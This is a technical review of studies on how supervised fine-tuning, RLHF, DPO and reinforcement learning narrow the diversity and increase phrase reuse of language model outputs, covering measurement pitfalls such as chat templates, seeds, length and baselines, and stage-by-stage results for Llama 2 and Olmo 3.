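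The averages also hide any variation among prompts, and the paper has no breakdown by type of prompt. The five prompts it illustrates all ask for explanation or advice, on topics such as quantum computing, stress and working from home. Answers to such questions tend to follow a conventional outline, so the reuse share could be quite different for a request for a poem.

### Aligning a hundred answers

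Li and colleagues aligned the samples with MAFFT, a program biologists use to line up protein, DNA or RNA sequences. It has a text setting that accepts arbitrary characters, and it handles insertions, deletions and substitutions. The researchers found that it worked well on answers that diverge at one point and converge again later.

They turned the alignments into a curve of overlap from the beginning of the answers to the end:

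1. Align the 100 samples for one prompt, character by character.
2. Discard every position that fewer than five samples share.
3. At each remaining position, compute the proportion of pairs of samples that match.
4. Reduce the sequence to 100 points by averaging neighbouring positions.
5. Average the results over the 80 prompts and smooth the curve.

If 60 of the 100 samples have the same letter at some position and the other 40 have gaps there, 1,770 of the 4,950 pairs match, so the overlap is 36%. The caption under the published curve gives a different definition, the number of samples aligned with at least five others, which would be 60 here. A higher curve means more overlap under either definition, but its height is a percentage of pairs under the first and a number of samples under the second.

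The fourth step makes alignments of different lengths comparable. If 2,000 positions remain for one prompt, each of the 100 points averages 20 of them. The fiftieth point is the middle of the retained positions, which may not be the middle of a typical answer.

The base models' overlap is low throughout. The tuned models' overlap is higher at every point and highest near the two ends, so their answers tend to start alike, vary more in the middle and then converge. Their curve also has a wider spread, which Li and colleagues attribute to answers converging at different places for different prompts.

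Part of the difference at the end may come from where the texts stop. A tuned model usually finishes its answer, often with a concluding sentence or two. A base model may continue until it reaches the maximum length and so get cut off at an arbitrary point. Li and colleagues do not state the length limit, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

The sampling settings are also in doubt. Li and colleagues write in the text that they controlled for n-gram diversity, which implies p = 0.7 for the base models. But the caption gives 0.9 for both kinds of model, as do the captions for the other models in the appendix and the project page. If the captions are right, the curve compares the tuned models with base models at their more varied setting, and some of the gap reflects that difference in overall variety. The n-gram counts do not have this problem, because their caption and the appendix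 both give 0.7 for the base models and 0.9 for the tuned ones.

### Anchor spans

To show what the samples have in common, Li and colleagues searched each alignment for anchor spans, which are strings of at least 30 characters that occur at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the samples. Thirty characters is not very long. For example, "trees stop producing chlorophyll", from the invented answers about autumn leaves, has 32. A string that occurs at two different positions counts as two spans.

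Many candidates overlap because any long shared sentence contains shorter strings that also qualify. The researchers therefore ranked the candidates by the number of samples that contain them, and then by length. They picked the top candidate, updated the counts of the others so that no sample counted twice for overlapping strings, and picked again, stopping after at most six spans.

For example, suppose that in the samples for the Python prompt, "Python and JavaScript are two popular programming languages" occurs in 70 and "two popular programming languages with" occurs in 55, and that the two strings overlap in 50 of those 55. Once the procedure has picked the first string, the count for the second drops from 55 to 5, so the next pick is likely to come from another part of the answer.

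Li and colleagues drew the selected spans as a Sankey diagram, in which each box is an anchor span and bands of varying width connect the boxes. A band from one box to another represents the answers that contain the first span and later the second, whatever text comes between them. For the prompt about Python and JavaScript, nearly all 100 of the tuned model's answers share several long spans word for word and in the same order. The answers differ mostly in the text between these spans, which is how a model can produce many different n-grams in total and still reuse long phrases.

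A second prompt asked for an explanation of gene editing with CRISPR-Cas9 and its ethical implications. The tuned 70B model again produced several anchor spans in a fixed order, while the base model had none, even at p = 0.7. The appendix has diagrams for both model sizes on four prompts that Li and colleagues chose at random from the 80, one of which is the Python and JavaScript prompt again. They also plotted the proportion of samples that belong to an anchor span and found the same contrast between base and tuned models. This plot matters more than the individual diagrams because it covers all the prompts, although its caption again gives p = 0.9 for both base and tuned models.

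The lack of anchor spans in the base models seems to conflict with the finding that their most common 10-gram appears in about 30% of samples, since ten tokens usually cover more than 30 characters and 30% is above the 20% threshold. One possible explanation is that some base samples repeat the question at the start and others repeat it halfway through. An n-gram count adds all of these together, but the alignment may put the copies at different positions. Another possibility is that the prompts in the diagrams have less reuse than the average prompt. Either way, the contrast between base and tuned models looks sharper in the diagrams than in the 10-gram count.

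Li and colleagues call the sequence of anchor spans a blueprint and suggest that it helps a tuned model plan a long answer. This is an interpretation, and the counts don't show whether it is correct.

### Which tuned models did the experiment use?

Li and colleagues call all their tuned models "RLHF models", but the label covers several kinds of training. At the start of the paper, where they compare how well models predict existing text, they list two tuned versions of Llama 2, Meta's Llama 2-Chat and the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 2. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the name "Tulu 2" for models with supervised fine-tuning only, and "Tulu 2+DPO" for the versions they trained further on preferences. So a reader cannot tell from the name "Tulu 2" whether Li and colleagues used a preference-tuned model.

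The RLHF model used for the phrase counts was probably Llama 2-Chat. The diagrams are labeled only "Llama 2 70B RLHF" and "Llama 2 7B RLHF", but Li and colleagues use "RLHF Llama 2" for the Chat version in an appendix on a word-guessing test. The 60% figure can't safely be attributed to one model, because its caption doesn't give a model size or checkpoint, and the same sentence with the same figure also appears under the charts for other models.

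Llama 2-Chat's training combined reinforcement learning with a method that resembles supervised fine-tuning. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained five successive RLHF versions and used only rejection sampling up to the fourth. In rejection sampling, the model generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model selects the best, and the model then learns to imitate it. Meta added PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, only after the fourth version. It ran rejection sampling only with the 70B model and trained the smaller models on the answers. The tuned 7B model therefore learned in part by imitating the tuned 70B model, so reuse in the smaller model is not fully independent evidence.

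The experiment also can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the supervised fine-tuning before it. Li and colleagues conclude that RLHF models reuse more long n-grams "than models not trained using Reinforcement Learning". But if the tuned model was Llama 2-Chat, the only models they counted without reinforcement learning were the base models, so the result applies to post-training as a whole.

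Ivison and colleagues had already released models suitable for separating the stages: Tulu 2, the supervised version, and Tulu 2+DPO, both built on Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. Counting shared n-grams in the outputs of the base model, Tulu 2 and Tulu 2+DPO would have shown how much each stage adds to phrase reuse. The result would not necessarily hold for PPO. It would also depend on the fine-tuning data, because a model can learn another tuned model's stock phrases from its training examples without any preference tuning of its own. Tulu 2's 326,154 examples included 114,046 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT, and tens of thousands of answers written by GPT-4.

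Li and colleagues also do not state whether they used the template that normally marks a question to a chat model as the user's message, or how they presented the questions to the base models. A base model given only the question may continue with an answer, a forum thread or a list of further questions. Its 100 samples would then share few phrases partly because they are different kinds of document, and the comparison would exaggerate how much tuning narrows the wording of answers.

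Li and colleagues name the small range of models as a key limitation. They also wanted to repeat the tuning with different random seeds, but it would have cost too much. Without such repeats, we can't know how much the 60% would change if Meta tuned the same base model again.

### Counts on later models

Nobody seems to have published the same count for models released in 2025 or 2026, though there may be one in an appendix. *Accelerated Test-Time Scaling with Model-Free Speculative Sampling* (2025) has the closest later figures. It studies how to speed up text generation by guessing the next tokens from earlier attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason step by step, produced 16 solutions to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Up to 97% of the 2-grams and 80% of the 4-grams recurred.

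That 80% is not comparable with the 60% for Llama 2. It is the percentage of all 4-grams in the solutions that occur at least twice, including repeats within a single solution, whereas the 60% is the percentage of samples that contain one particular 10-gram. Mathematical working also repeats the same expressions many times. The figures for the solutions don't include a base model for comparison, so they don't show whether tuning increased the overlap.

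*Artificial Hivemind* covers more models: 25, with 50 outputs per query from each. The researchers found verbatim overlaps within each model's answers, as expected, but also between different models' answers and between answers to paraphrases of the same query. An experiment on one model family can't detect overlap between different developers' models. If models from different companies produce the same phrase, the cause is unlikely to be an accident of one tuning run.

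The work by Yang and colleagues is closer in design to the Llama 2 experiment, and Ari Holtzman is an author of both. They sampled 50 outputs per prompt from base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and its successor Llama 3, with p = 0.9 for all models and the official chat templates for the tuned ones. They estimated the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, which they call the branching factor. They chose this over counting phrases because, they argue, vocabulary size and output length often distort n-gram diversity. The branching factor was usually two to five times lower in the tuned models, and could be ten times lower at the start of an answer, for example 1.2 instead of 12.

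This result fits the strong overlap that Li and colleagues found at the start of tuned answers, but a low branching factor does not by itself mean that samples share phrases. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor also tends to fall in base models as the text gets longer, yet Li and colleagues found little overlap among base samples at any point. The text can become predictable within each base sample even when the samples differ from one another.

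## What makes a comparison of base and tuned models fair?

In the Llama 2 experiment, the researchers did not specify how they formatted the prompts, where they cut off the texts or whether they removed words copied from the question. Choices like these can change the number of shared phrases even if the models stay the same, so they can exaggerate or hide the difference between a base model and its tuned version.

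### Decoding settings

Researchers can give both models the same sampling settings or choose settings that make their outputs about equally varied, as Li and colleagues did.

Sampling both models at the same settings captures the whole change in output. If the temperature is 1 and no tokens are excluded, any difference comes from the probabilities the models learned. A comparison at a real product's settings measures how much repetition its users would encounter.

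Researchers can use matched settings, which give both models the same overall variety, to test the narrower question of whether the tuned model reuses more long phrases than the base model. Lowering p for the base model increases its reuse, so matching shrinks the difference. Matching can also remove a real effect if tuning makes both short and long phrases more likely to recur. The comparison might then find no difference, even though the tuned model repeats itself much more at the settings people use. If researchers matched the models on shared 10-grams per pair, the two would have equal phrase reuse by construction.

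A match also holds only for the prompt format in which it was made. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that raising the temperature added less variety with a chat template than with the instruction alone.

### Length

Longer texts have more chances to share a phrase. Two samples of 100 tokens contain 91 10-grams each, which gives 8,281 possible matches. Doubling both lengths gives 36,481. Length alone will therefore make reuse look higher for the tuned model if it writes longer answers, or for the base model if it runs on until the token limit. A base model that loops produces few different phrases in each sample, which lowers its reuse across samples once the program deletes duplicates within each sample.

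The simplest control is to cut all texts to the same length. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) did this when it compared 23 tuned open-weight models with people. The models' responses averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585. The paper measured overlap in wording as the number of four-character strings that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. Two answers from the same model scored 0.275 on average, and answers from two people scored 0.133. Cutting every text to 500 characters barely narrowed the gap, from 0.141 to 0.138.

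But cutting responses to a length limit shortened 80% of the models' responses and only 38% of the human ones, so the comparison was largely between the openings of model answers and complete human answers. Tuned Llama 2 answers overlap most near their beginning and end, so a short limit could overstate how much they share on average. Reporting results for both the full and the shortened texts is safer.

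Some models also write out their reasoning before answering. Davey and colleagues kept this text for five Qwen3 models, four of which hit the token limit in 12% to 19% of responses. A study of phrase reuse in answers should remove the reasoning first and report how many answers remain unfinished.

### Broken outputs

A model that produces gibberish can look varied because gibberish rarely repeats. In Davey and colleagues' study, the smallest Gemma 3 models seemed unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque because they produced incoherent strings of characters. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports the same problem in small base models trained repeatedly on their own outputs. After three rounds, 93% of the samples from one model, Granite-3.3-2B, contained long runs of symbols, yet almost all of its 4-grams were still unique.

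A base model is more likely than a tuned one to produce text that doesn't answer the question, and these failures usually exaggerate the difference in reuse between the two models. Researchers can count the failures and repeat the analysis without them. But removing them selects the base samples most similar to the tuned model's output, so the results with and without the failures are both useful.

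### Chat templates

A chat template wraps the user's message in markers that identify who is speaking. Developers use it in tuning, and the program that runs the model normally adds it without showing the user. Yun and colleagues compared this format with the bare instruction in five tuned models, at temperature 1 and p = 0.9. In six of their tasks, they sampled 10 responses to each of 512 prompts and measured the distance in meaning between responses. The bare instruction gave more varied responses in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task. For one set of short stories, the average distance for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

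The special markers are only part of the cause. Yun and colleagues replaced them with meaningless ones, and in another test kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both versions gave less variety than the bare instruction. With the full template, the models also had lower token entropy over the first 50 tokens. These results concern meaning and token probabilities, so they don't show how much the template adds to the reuse of long phrases.

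If researchers give a tuned model its template and a base model the bare question, the difference includes the effect of the template as well as that of the training. Dropping the template creates another problem, because the tuned model may no longer behave as its developers intended. Yun and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model themselves and tested how well it followed instructions and solved maths problems:

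| Model and prompt format | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Tuned with template, tested with template | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Tuned with template, tested without | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Tuned without template, tested without | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Without its template, the tuned model scored slightly below the base model on both tests. Some of the variety regained by removing the template may therefore come from switching off part of the tuning. But the version tuned without a template kept its skills and was still more varied than the version with one. The gain was large for factual questions (0.72 against 0.50) and small for the short stories (0.40 against 0.36).

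The best control is to test both models in both formats. Plain labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:" make the base model more likely to reply, and they avoid markers that it may never have seen. Adding example answers would help further, but the model might copy phrases from them.

### Structured output

Software often asks a model to reply in a data format such as JSON. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, tested whether this changes the answer by giving 44 models 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and drawing four samples for each. For the prompt "Pick a word", "serendipity" made up 41% of answers in ordinary chat and 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

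Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were, given the answers of the other 43 models. Asking for JSON lowered the average across all prompts from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, and asking for XML had a similar effect. Asking for YAML or CSV had no significant effect, and asking for an answer in square brackets made the answers slightly more surprising. Using software to force valid JSON added little to the effect of asking for it.

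These figures mostly describe agreement between models. Within a single model, the ratio of different answers to samples fell only from 0.42 to 0.39. The format can still change which answer a model repeats. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named cerulean as a colour in none of 20 chat samples but in all 20 JSON samples. A comparison should therefore ask both models for the same format and remove the format's labels before counting, since every valid reply contains them.

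Researchers also need to check for invalid replies. Two models produced valid CSV only about 1% of the time, and for one of them Parikh's measure initially rose by 1.49 bits, which a careless analysis would have mistaken for greater variety.

### Copied and required phrases

A model that restates the question more often will show more reuse, because its samples copy the same words from the prompt. A strict way to correct for this is to mark any run of, say, five or more words that also appears in the prompt, and ignore every n-gram that overlaps it. Deleting only the n-grams that occur in the prompt would leave in a 10-gram with nine copied words and one new word.

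The task may also require certain phrases. An answer about CRISPR may give its full name, "clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats". The name is only six words, but a tokenizer could split it into ten or more tokens, so it alone might count as a shared 10-gram. Required phrases raise reuse in every model that answers the question, but least in a base model that goes off topic.

Human answers can help separate required phrases from free choices. If several people independently use the same phrase, it is probably a technical name or a standard expression. If only the model's samples share it, the model probably had alternatives. Answers from other tuned models are a weaker guide, because models from different developers can overuse the same phrases. The analyst can list the required phrases before seeing the results and report the counts with and without them.

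### Number of samples

With K samples, the largest reuse share can't be lower than 1/K, which is 1% for 100 samples and 10% for 10. The measure is also biased upwards, because it is based on whichever phrase happened to occur most often.

Suppose a model can use 20 phrases, each of which appears in 20% of its answers independently of the others. No phrase has a true share above 20%, but the measured maximum is higher:

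| Samples (K) | Minimum possible | Expected largest reuse share | Expected shared phrases per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 68% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10% | 45% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 28% | 0.8 |

The last column stays the same because it is an average over pairs. If a phrase g has probability $p_g$ of appearing in a sample, two independent samples both contain it with probability $p_g^2$. The expected number of shared phrases per pair is therefore

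$$\sum_g p_g^2$$

whatever the value of K. In the example, this is 20 × 0.2², or 0.8. More samples make the estimate more precise without changing its expected value.

The upward bias is greatest when no phrase clearly leads, which is more typical of base models. Taking too few samples therefore tends to hide part of the difference between base and tuned models. Using the same K for both doesn't remove this bias. A better method is to find the most common phrase in half of the samples and measure its share in the other half. In the example, this would give 20% on average.

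The unique n-gram proportion has a similar problem because it usually falls as the pool grows. Davey and colleagues had 50 samples per prompt from each model but only about three human answers, so they compared texts in pairs instead.

### Random seeds

A computer generates random draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed normally gives the same draws. If two requests use the same seed, their outputs may not be independent.

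Liu and Han studied this problem in vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number $q_v$ from an exponential distribution for every token v in the vocabulary. It then outputs the token with the largest value of

$$\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. Each token wins with exactly the right probability over many draws. However, if a user sets one seed for a whole batch, every request gets the same values of q at each step. A token with a very small q can then win in many answers at once, even when the prompts are unrelated. In one test, the word "in" appeared at the same step in 262 of 800 texts, compared with about 5 expected from its rate at other steps.

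Most of the paper is about recursive training, in which a model learns from its own outputs over several rounds and the shared phrases become more common. A comparison of base and tuned models has no such loop, but some of the effect appeared before any of this training. When requests shared a seed, 6% to 9% of samples from five base models began with the same three words as another sample, compared with at most 0.3% when each request had its own seed.

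Identical prompts can produce exact copies instead of independent samples. Liu and Han ran a sampling call from an earlier research project, which sent 64 identical prompts and asked for 64 samples from each. It should have returned 4,096 independent texts, but only 64 were different, each copied 64 times. In a study of phrase reuse, 100 requests with the same prompt and seed could return one sample 100 times, which would give even a base model a reuse share of 100%. This mistake would hide the difference between the base and tuned models if it affected both, or create a false difference if it affected only one.

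The safest approach is to give each sample its own seed. Asking for all of a prompt's samples in a single vLLM request also works, because vLLM gives each sample within a request a different seed. Sending several requests in one call with one seed does not work, because every request starts from that seed. SGLang, a similar program, uses the same seed even for samples within one request when its deterministic mode is on. Checking for exact duplicates can miss a shared seed, because small rounding differences can change the text. When vLLM reran one model with the same prompts and seed, only 13% of the texts were identical. A better check is whether base-model answers to unrelated prompts often begin with the same words.

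### Baselines

Some overlap would occur between any two texts. To estimate it, an analyst can count the n-grams that a model's answers to different prompts share. If pairs of answers from a tuned model share three 10-grams on average when the prompt is the same and 0.5 when the prompts differ, stock phrases that the model uses on any subject could account for about 0.5 of the three. Without this baseline, general habits of style would look like repetition specific to the prompt.

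Human answers provide another standard, since people also use similar words when they answer the same question. Davey and colleagues used 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, each with replies written by at least three volunteers. Their measure of shared wording was higher for models than for people by 0.174 in English but by only 0.001 in Basque.

This compares many answers from one model with single answers from different people, because the researchers couldn't ask the same person to answer afresh 50 times. A group of people differs in knowledge and style, so its answers should vary more than one person's would. Davey and colleagues therefore also compared different models with different people, measuring how similar their answers were in meaning. Two answers from one model scored 0.857, answers from two different models 0.750, and answers from two people 0.657. Using different models instead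 of one thus reduces the gap with people from 0.200 to 0.093. The right baseline depends on the question, and it is also disputed in the case of *Artificial Hivemind*.

### Uncertainty

A study with 80 prompts and 100 samples per prompt has 396,000 pairs of samples that share a prompt, but these pairs are not independent. If every sample for one prompt contains the same sentence, all 4,950 pairs for that prompt reflect the same fact. A margin of error based on the number of pairs would be far too small.

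Davey and colleagues instead calculated one difference for each prompt, and the same method works for base and tuned models. To get a 95% confidence interval for the average difference, the analyst draws 80 prompts at random from the original 80, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Davey and colleagues also randomly flipped the sign of each prompt's difference to test whether chance could explain the average, and they corrected for the number of comparisons.

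Prompts can also come in groups, such as languages. The interval for their main result, a gap of 0.200 in similarity of meaning, was 0.186 to 0.214 when they resampled prompts alone. It widened to 0.169 to 0.228 when they resampled languages first and then prompts within each language. A study with several prompts on each topic should resample the topics in the same way. None of these intervals covers the variation between training runs. Measuring that would require tuning the base model more than once.

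### A protocol for comparing two models

1. Choose at least 80 prompts across several types of task, and list the phrases that each task requires.
2. Draw 100 samples per prompt from each model, with a different seed for every sample.
3. Test both models with plain labels and with the tuned model's chat template, and record any system prompt.
4. Use temperature 1 with no cutoff, then repeat with p = 0.9. For a matched comparison, try several values of p for the base model.
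5. Remove reasoning text and format labels. Mark phrases copied from the prompt, and report how many outputs are broken or unfinished.
6. Count shared 5-, 10- and 25-grams per pair, for full texts and for texts cut to equal length. Find the most common 10-gram in half of the samples and measure its share in the other half.
7. Calculate the same pairwise counts for samples from different prompts and, if possible, for human answers.
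8. Calculate the difference between the models for each prompt, then resample the prompts to get a 95% interval.

Without the matched comparison, this takes 64,000 samples, with 8,000 for each combination of two models, two formats and two settings. Davey and colleagues generated seven times as many, some with a 235-billion-parameter model, in under 130 GPU-hours.

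## Which stage of training narrows the output?

Supervised fine-tuning can remove most of the variety in a model's output before preference tuning begins, and preference tuning can then remove more. How much each stage removes seems to depend on the example answers and on how varied the output still is when the stage starts. This evidence comes from studies that measured token probabilities, short n-grams, meaning and style. None counted the long phrases that samples share after each stage, so how much each stage adds to phrase reuse is still unknown.

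### The dispute over OpenAI's models

The 2023 reply to janus compared OpenAI's base model code-davinci-002 with two models built on it, the supervised text-davinci-002 and the RLHF-tuned text-davinci-003. An early version of the reply used the older davinci as the base model, until commenters pointed out the mistake.

The main test looked at a single token, the number a model gives when asked for a random integer. On janus's original prompt, text-davinci-002 collapsed onto 97 and text-davinci-003 did not. Across four prompts, including imitations of a Python session and a Unix shell, no model consistently had the highest or lowest entropy. The entropies are approximate because OpenAI's interface did not return a probability for every token.

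The reply also repeated a story test in which a narrator argues with a man about whether machines have rights. janus had noticed that the tuned model tended to end this story with someone leaving. The older davinci, which has no instruction tuning, also ended six of ten stories that way, and three more fell into loops. But these samples used a temperature of 0.3, which leaves even a base model little randomness.

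The reply's theoretical argument was based on the KL penalty, which RLHF includes and ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't. If the KL divergence between two distributions is small enough, their entropies must also be close, so the penalty should limit how far RLHF can narrow a model. But in Ouyang and colleagues' procedure, the penalty keeps the model near the SFT model, so it can't restore variety that SFT has already removed. The penalty may also be too small to prevent narrowing. If the reference model answers 97 in 1% of cases and the tuned model always does, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.05, this subtracts only 0.23 from the reward.

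People who used the models for longer texts had a different impression. One commenter, who had written a lot of poetry with them, ranked davinci as the most varied, then text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003. After OpenAI published its GPT-4 report, the reply was updated to acknowledge that RLHF had lowered the entropy of GPT-4's answers to test questions. The original finding therefore shows only that a model without RLHF collapsed on a one-token task where its RLHF-trained successor did not.

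### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RLHF

Kirk and colleagues had more control over the comparison because they trained the summarisation models themselves. They fine-tuned the 7B version of Meta's first LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They then trained this SFT model further with PPO, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries.

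Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and measured diversity with EAD, the average distance between sentence embeddings, and a score from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The RLHF model's 16 summaries of a post varied much less than the SFT model's in EAD and embedding distance, but the NLI scores hardly differed. They found the same pattern in OPT, another Meta model family, across a range of sizes.

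Across summaries of different posts, the gap in diversity between SFT and RLHF was much smaller, with all charted EAD scores between about 0.80 and 0.90. This comparison also included best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its summaries were at least as varied as the SFT model's in EAD and embedding distance. Selecting with a reward model is therefore not enough to make summaries of different posts alike, which suggests that the reinforcement learning itself contributes to the narrowing. The chart for repeated summaries of one post leaves out best-of-16, so it doesn't show whether the same is true there.

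The diversity comparison doesn't include a base model either, so it shows that RLHF reduced the variety left after SFT, but not how much SFT itself had reduced it.

Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity in their initial tests on instruction following. They suspect that their measures suit short texts better, and note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers. The SFT model may also have been narrow already. For this task they used models from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project that trained its SFT model on answers from text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model.

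They also tested whether a larger KL penalty would preserve more variety. The larger penalty lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected, but it also made summaries of the same post less diverse. This is surprising because a larger penalty should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model.

### Olmo 3 after each stage

Later studies attributed the loss of diversity to different stages. According to a summary by Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) pointed to the reward step in creative tasks, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) to DPO in story writing, and Dang and colleagues (2025) to SFT in reasoning. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the tasks and training data could explain why they differ.

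Karouzos and colleagues looked for the cause in Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases a checkpoint after every stage. They tested 13 models with 7 billion parameters:

- **Base:** one model, before any post-training.
- **Think:** three models. SFT used about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
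- **Instruct:** three models. SFT started from the Think line's SFT model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, without the reasoning. DPO and reinforcement learning followed here too.
- **RL-Zero:** six models, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The 15 tasks ranged from summaries, maths and programming to stories and contested questions. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 samples at temperature 0.6 with p = 0.95, and they removed the reasoning before scoring the answers. Their main measure of semantic diversity was

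$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

where K is the number of samples and e_i is the embedding of sample i. The score is 0 if all embeddings point in the same direction and higher if the samples differ more in meaning.

The base model averaged 0.32. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining diversity |
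|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The sampling settings don't explain losses this large. The study's settings lowered the base model's diversity by only 11% compared with the settings recommended for that model, a temperature of 1 and p = 0.7.

The −38 for Instruct compares the Instruct SFT model with the base model, but Instruct training started from the Think SFT model, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity. The second round of SFT raised this to 62%, DPO reduced it to 39%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 34%. On average, DPO removed about as much diversity as the second round of SFT had restored.

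The effect of each stage also varied widely by task. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 63 points on CRUXEval, where the model predicts a program's output, but only 4 on HumanEval, where it writes short programs. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO added 21 points and reinforcement learning then removed 37.

The Think line's larger loss at SFT does not hold for every task, although the text describes it as uniform across all 15. The Instruct SFT model's output was less varied than the Think SFT model's on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions (0.172 against 0.191), and on WildBench, a set of real user requests (0.129 against 0.160). On both tasks, the second round of SFT narrowed the output further.

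### How much the training data explain

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's loss of variety at SFT mainly to its two teacher models. If two similar models wrote all the example answers, the examples cover only a small part of the range of acceptable answers, and the tuned model reproduces that part. The Instruct data came from more sources, which would explain why the second round of SFT restored some variety.

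This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The Instruct data also omit the reasoning and include examples of function calling, in which a model sends requests to other software. The second round also continued training a model that was already narrow, and retraining may have changed its diversity regardless of where the examples came from. A direct test would train the same base model twice on the same prompts, once with answers from two teachers and once with answers from many. According to the abstract, data composition determines the collapse, but the design only shows that the two vary together.

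The teachers had also been through post-training. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 went through RLHF. The 62% loss in the Think line therefore doesn't measure how much variety a model would lose by imitating human answers. As with text-davinci-002, the model may have learned the narrowness of other tuned models during SFT.

The source of the SFT data could help reconcile the two main studies. In the summarisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the SFT model was trained on human summaries, and its output stayed much more varied than the RLHF model's. In Olmo 3, the SFT models were trained largely on the output of tuned models, and most of the loss of variety had occurred by the end of the first round of SFT. Perhaps the narrowing begins when a model first learns from a tuned model's answers or from a reward, whichever stage that happens in. Neither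 study tests this, and they also differ in model, task and sampling settings.

The effect of DPO also depends on the model it starts from. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little effect in the Think line because SFT had already removed most of the variety, so the preferred and rejected answers were both close to what the model usually wrote. The Instruct model still had more variety for DPO to remove.

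### What the reinforcement learning results show

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning differs from RLHF. According to Karouzos and colleagues, it has no KL penalty and its rewards are verifiable, meaning that a program can check, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. The small changes of +4 and −5 points are therefore weak evidence about training against a reward model fitted to human preferences. DPO is the nearest equivalent to RLHF in this pipeline.

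The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm by itself. On many tasks these models had hardly changed from the base model, so we would expect them to keep most of its variety. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. In comparisons of stories, they won about as often as the base model.

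The average also obscures a large drop in diversity on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions. On Alpaca, the variant that Karouzos and colleagues call RL-Zero-General won 77% of comparisons with the base model, the highest rate among the RL-Zero models, but its semantic diversity fell from 0.319 to 0.155. So reinforcement learning can halve a model's semantic diversity on a task without prior SFT or DPO. Two other variants, one trained on code and the other on instruction following, lost almost as much diversity on Alpaca without a similar gain in quality.

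A larger gain in accuracy doesn't always reduce the diversity score, though. A code variant with longer training solved about two-thirds of the HumanEval problems on its first attempt, far more than the base model, and had a higher diversity score (0.439 compared with 0.411). This score includes differences between incorrect programs, so it doesn't show that the correct solutions were equally varied.

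### Does the reasoning trace cause the loss?

Unlike the Instruct models, the Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this difference in format could itself affect diversity. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues began each Think model's response with an empty reasoning block, so that the model went straight to the answer.

They conclude that in "no case does suppression recover diversity" and that the loss lies in the model's weights. Their summarisation results contradict the first claim. The win rates below are the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1-mini preferred the model's summary to a reference summary.

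| Dataset | Base diversity | Think diversity | Think diversity without reasoning | Think win rate | Think win rate without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0% | 73.9% |

Removing the reasoning restored about 84% of the lost diversity on TL;DR, 69% on CNN/DailyMail and 21% on XSum. It also raised the diversity scores of the SFT and DPO Think models on all three datasets, so the effect is unlikely to be a chance result for one checkpoint.

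The summaries also became worse. The win rate fell below the base model's 26.0% on TL;DR and to about the base model's 47.7% on CNN/DailyMail. Some of the extra diversity may therefore come from poor summaries that fail in different ways. The Think models had also learned to reason before answering, so an empty reasoning block was unfamiliar to them. On XSum, the win rate stayed far above the base model's 26.7%, but the smallest share of diversity returned there.

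The conclusion is better supported on the other tasks. Without reasoning, diversity barely changed on GSM8K (from 0.051 to 0.052) and fell on HumanEval (from 0.117 to 0.060). It rose slightly on stories and precise instructions. The results suggest that the weights account for most of the loss on maths and code, while reasoning has a substantial effect on summaries. To test whether reasoning narrows good summaries, researchers would need to compare summaries of similar quality written with and without it.

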